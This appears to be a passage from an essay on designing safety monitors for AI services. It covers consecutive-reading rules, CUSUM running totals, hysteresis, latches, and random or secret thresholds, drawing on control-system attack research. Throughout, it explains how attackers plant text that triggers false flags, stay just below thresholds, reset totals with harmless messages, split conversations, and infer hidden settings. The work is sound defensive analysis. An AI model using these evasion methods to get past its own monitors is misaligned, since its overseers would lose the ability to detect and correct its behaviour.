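An attacker may want to set off the alarm to interrupt someone else's work. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrates this with language models. The attacker adds text to the template that a user's software wraps around each prompt, and the safeguard then flags harmless requests as unsafe. A second version of the attack tampers with the safeguard's training data. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the template attack as blocking most of a user's requests, but it summarizes earlier work and adds no new measurements.

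The template attack requires access to the user's software, and the user can stop it by finding and removing the added text. But some monitors also read files and search results, so an attacker might be able to plant a trigger in a shared document. There is little public evidence on how often this happens, and even less for safeguards with hysteresis or a latch, so the effect of memory has to be worked out from their rules.

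Without memory, an attacker has to contaminate every message they want the safeguard to block. Hysteresis makes the attack easier. With a raise threshold of 2 and a clear threshold of 0, a false trigger restricts an innocent user for two messages on average. Planted text that adds 1 to every later score extends that average to 6.3 messages, and text that adds 2 extends it to 44. With a single threshold of 2, the same additions would raise the average from 1.0 message to only 1.2 and 2, respectively.

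Timed restrictions are even easier to exploit if each new flag restarts the timer. An attacker who planted one flag every six days would keep a seven-day restriction in place indefinitely. With a latch, a single flag keeps the restriction in place until someone resets the latch.

A service can reduce this risk by recording where the flagged text came from. It can then block a dangerous passage in a shared file without counting it as a violation by the user who opened the file. But a malicious user could put harmful requests in a file to avoid having them counted. One compromise is to warn the user first, and count a violation only if the user continues with the flagged material.

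Urbina and colleagues suggest evaluating automatic responses by the harm a false response causes, not the number of false alarms. In earlier work, some of them designed a plant to ignore its sensors after an alarm and estimate its own state, and checked that a false alarm could never push it into an unsafe condition. The same standard favors reversible pauses for AI agents.

### Quick action on very high scores

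Adding an immediate trigger for high scores closes the largest gap in a consecutive-reading rule. Suppose the three-reading rule in the first table also acts at once on any score of 3.5 or more. An attacker can no longer score 5 without triggering the monitor, and the largest total they can reach in 12 readings without triggering it falls from 44 to 32. False triggers rise only slightly, from one in 296 safe readings to about one in 277. Middling scores still trigger the monitor only after three consecutive readings.

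The same trigger would add nothing to the CUSUM rule, which already acts on any single score above 3.05. A running total therefore responds quickly to extreme scores and more slowly to moderate ones.

A fast trigger relies on extreme scores being trustworthy, but some of the guard models that Pinneri and Louizos tested were confidently wrong about harmless replies. An attacker can also cause a false alarm by planting a single phrase that scores very high. Both weaknesses are reasons to make the immediate action a temporary hold and to require confirmation before a lasting restriction.

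An attacker can exploit the slower path differently, by staying in the middle range. If those cases go to human reviewers, many borderline requests could also overwhelm them. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) warns that predictable investigation rules invite evasion. For example, if investigators look only at attacks on the most valuable systems, an attacker can freely target those of moderate value. Reviewing a random sample of lower-scoring cases would make evasion riskier, but reviewers would spend most of that time on innocent users.

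### Keeping evidence across sessions

A running total offers little protection if it resets to zero with each conversation. In the CUSUM example, 120 messages in one conversation can have a total score of at most 122. The same number of messages can reach 366 if they are split into 120 single-message conversations, because each conversation gets its own allowance for a burst. Keeping one total for the whole account prevents this.

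The attacker can still use harmless messages to bring the total down. A score of 0 subtracts 2 from the total, so an attacker who repeats the scores 3, 0 and 0 keeps it below the limit of 4.1. In a plant, sensor readings come at a fixed rate, but a chatbot user decides how many messages to send, so the limit of about 1 per message doesn't restrict the total harm over a day.

One remedy is to reduce the total by a set amount per hour instead of per message. An attacker could then no longer lower the total by sending harmless messages. But an innocent person who sends hundreds of messages a day would collect more false evidence than someone who sends five, and would be more likely to face a restriction. Another option, a separate limit on the number of high scores per day, has the same bias against heavy users.

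Longer memory has other drawbacks. The service has to store a record of suspicion about each user, and several people may share an account. A determined attacker can escape that record by opening new accounts, while an honest user usually keeps the same one for years. A persistent total would also count repeated false flags on the same legitimate work as independent evidence, unless the service groups them.

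A service could keep only the running total, the date and the type of harm instead of every conversation. This protects privacy better, but makes it harder for a user to challenge the total or for a reviewer to correct it.

### Random thresholds

An attacker who doesn't know the current threshold can't be sure of staying just below it. Suppose a service uses a threshold of 1.5 half the time and 3 the other half. An attack just below 1.5 always succeeds, while one just below 3 does twice the harm but succeeds only half the time. If getting caught leaves the attacker with nothing, both average about 1.5, so the attacker gains nothing by taking the larger risk.

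The benefit is smaller than it looks because the lower threshold causes many more false alarms. In the running example, the mixture wrongly flags 3.4% of safe readings. A fixed threshold of about 1.8 has the same false-alarm rate and lets through 1.8 units of harm. Randomizing therefore reduces the harm by about a sixth.

*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) calculates the best mixture of thresholds for a simulated system of four water tanks. The defender chose among six thresholds, which produced a false alarm every 10 to 1,000,000 time steps on average. In two of the three scenarios, the best strategy used the loosest threshold half the time and a much stricter one, with a false alarm every 1,000 steps, a quarter of the time. The attackers mostly chose smaller attacks than the loosest threshold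 would have allowed.

The loosest threshold was the most common, but the occasional strict one caused most of the false alarms. The mixture as a whole produced about one false alarm every 3,750 steps. In the third scenario, where the most damaging attacks were more likely, the best mixture was stricter and produced about one every 285 steps.

The result assumes that the threshold stays the same throughout an attack and that the attacker gains nothing if an alarm goes off. Umsonst and colleagues note that an attacker who could watch the pattern of thresholds beforehand might do more damage. An AI service faces a harder problem because a user can send many requests and see which ones get through. The user may also keep whatever the model has already revealed, even if the service later closes the account.

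Changing the threshold at every reading would make it harder for an attacker to learn. In the two-threshold example, ten successive scores just below 3 would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of all passing. But an honest user with a steady score of 2 would trigger the alarm at about half of all readings, so the gate would chatter. Keeping one threshold for a whole conversation avoids the chatter, though two users with identical requests may still get different treatment.

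### Secret settings

Keeping the settings secret doesn't cause extra false alarms, but they may not stay secret. Umsonst showed that an attacker can accurately estimate the internal state of some detectors with memory, including exponential averages, if the attacker knows how the detector works and can read its sensors. Umsonst and Sandberg recommend designing for an attacker who eventually learns the whole system.

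The heater experiment does show that secrecy can delay an attacker. The attacker knew the design of the controller and the detector but not their current internal values, and had to work these out before attacking. With one type of controller, this took longer, and an attacker who started without knowing the controller's exact state set off the alarm. Adding random noise to the controller also exposed the attack. Secrecy could help an AI service in the same way if finding its thresholds takes many requests, because the search may look suspicious.

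*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviews two decades of this research and describes full knowledge as a useful worst case, though not a realistic assumption for every attacker. A developer can likewise choose a rule that limits the harm even if its settings leak, and treat secrecy as an extra layer of protection.

Secrecy also affects honest users, as it did with ClueBot NG's unexplained revert limit and Anthropic's undisclosed weakening of some replies. A service can keep its exact thresholds private while telling users that they are restricted, which material caused the restriction and how to appeal. This also gives an attacker some information, but an attacker can already tell from a blocked reply that the attempt failed.
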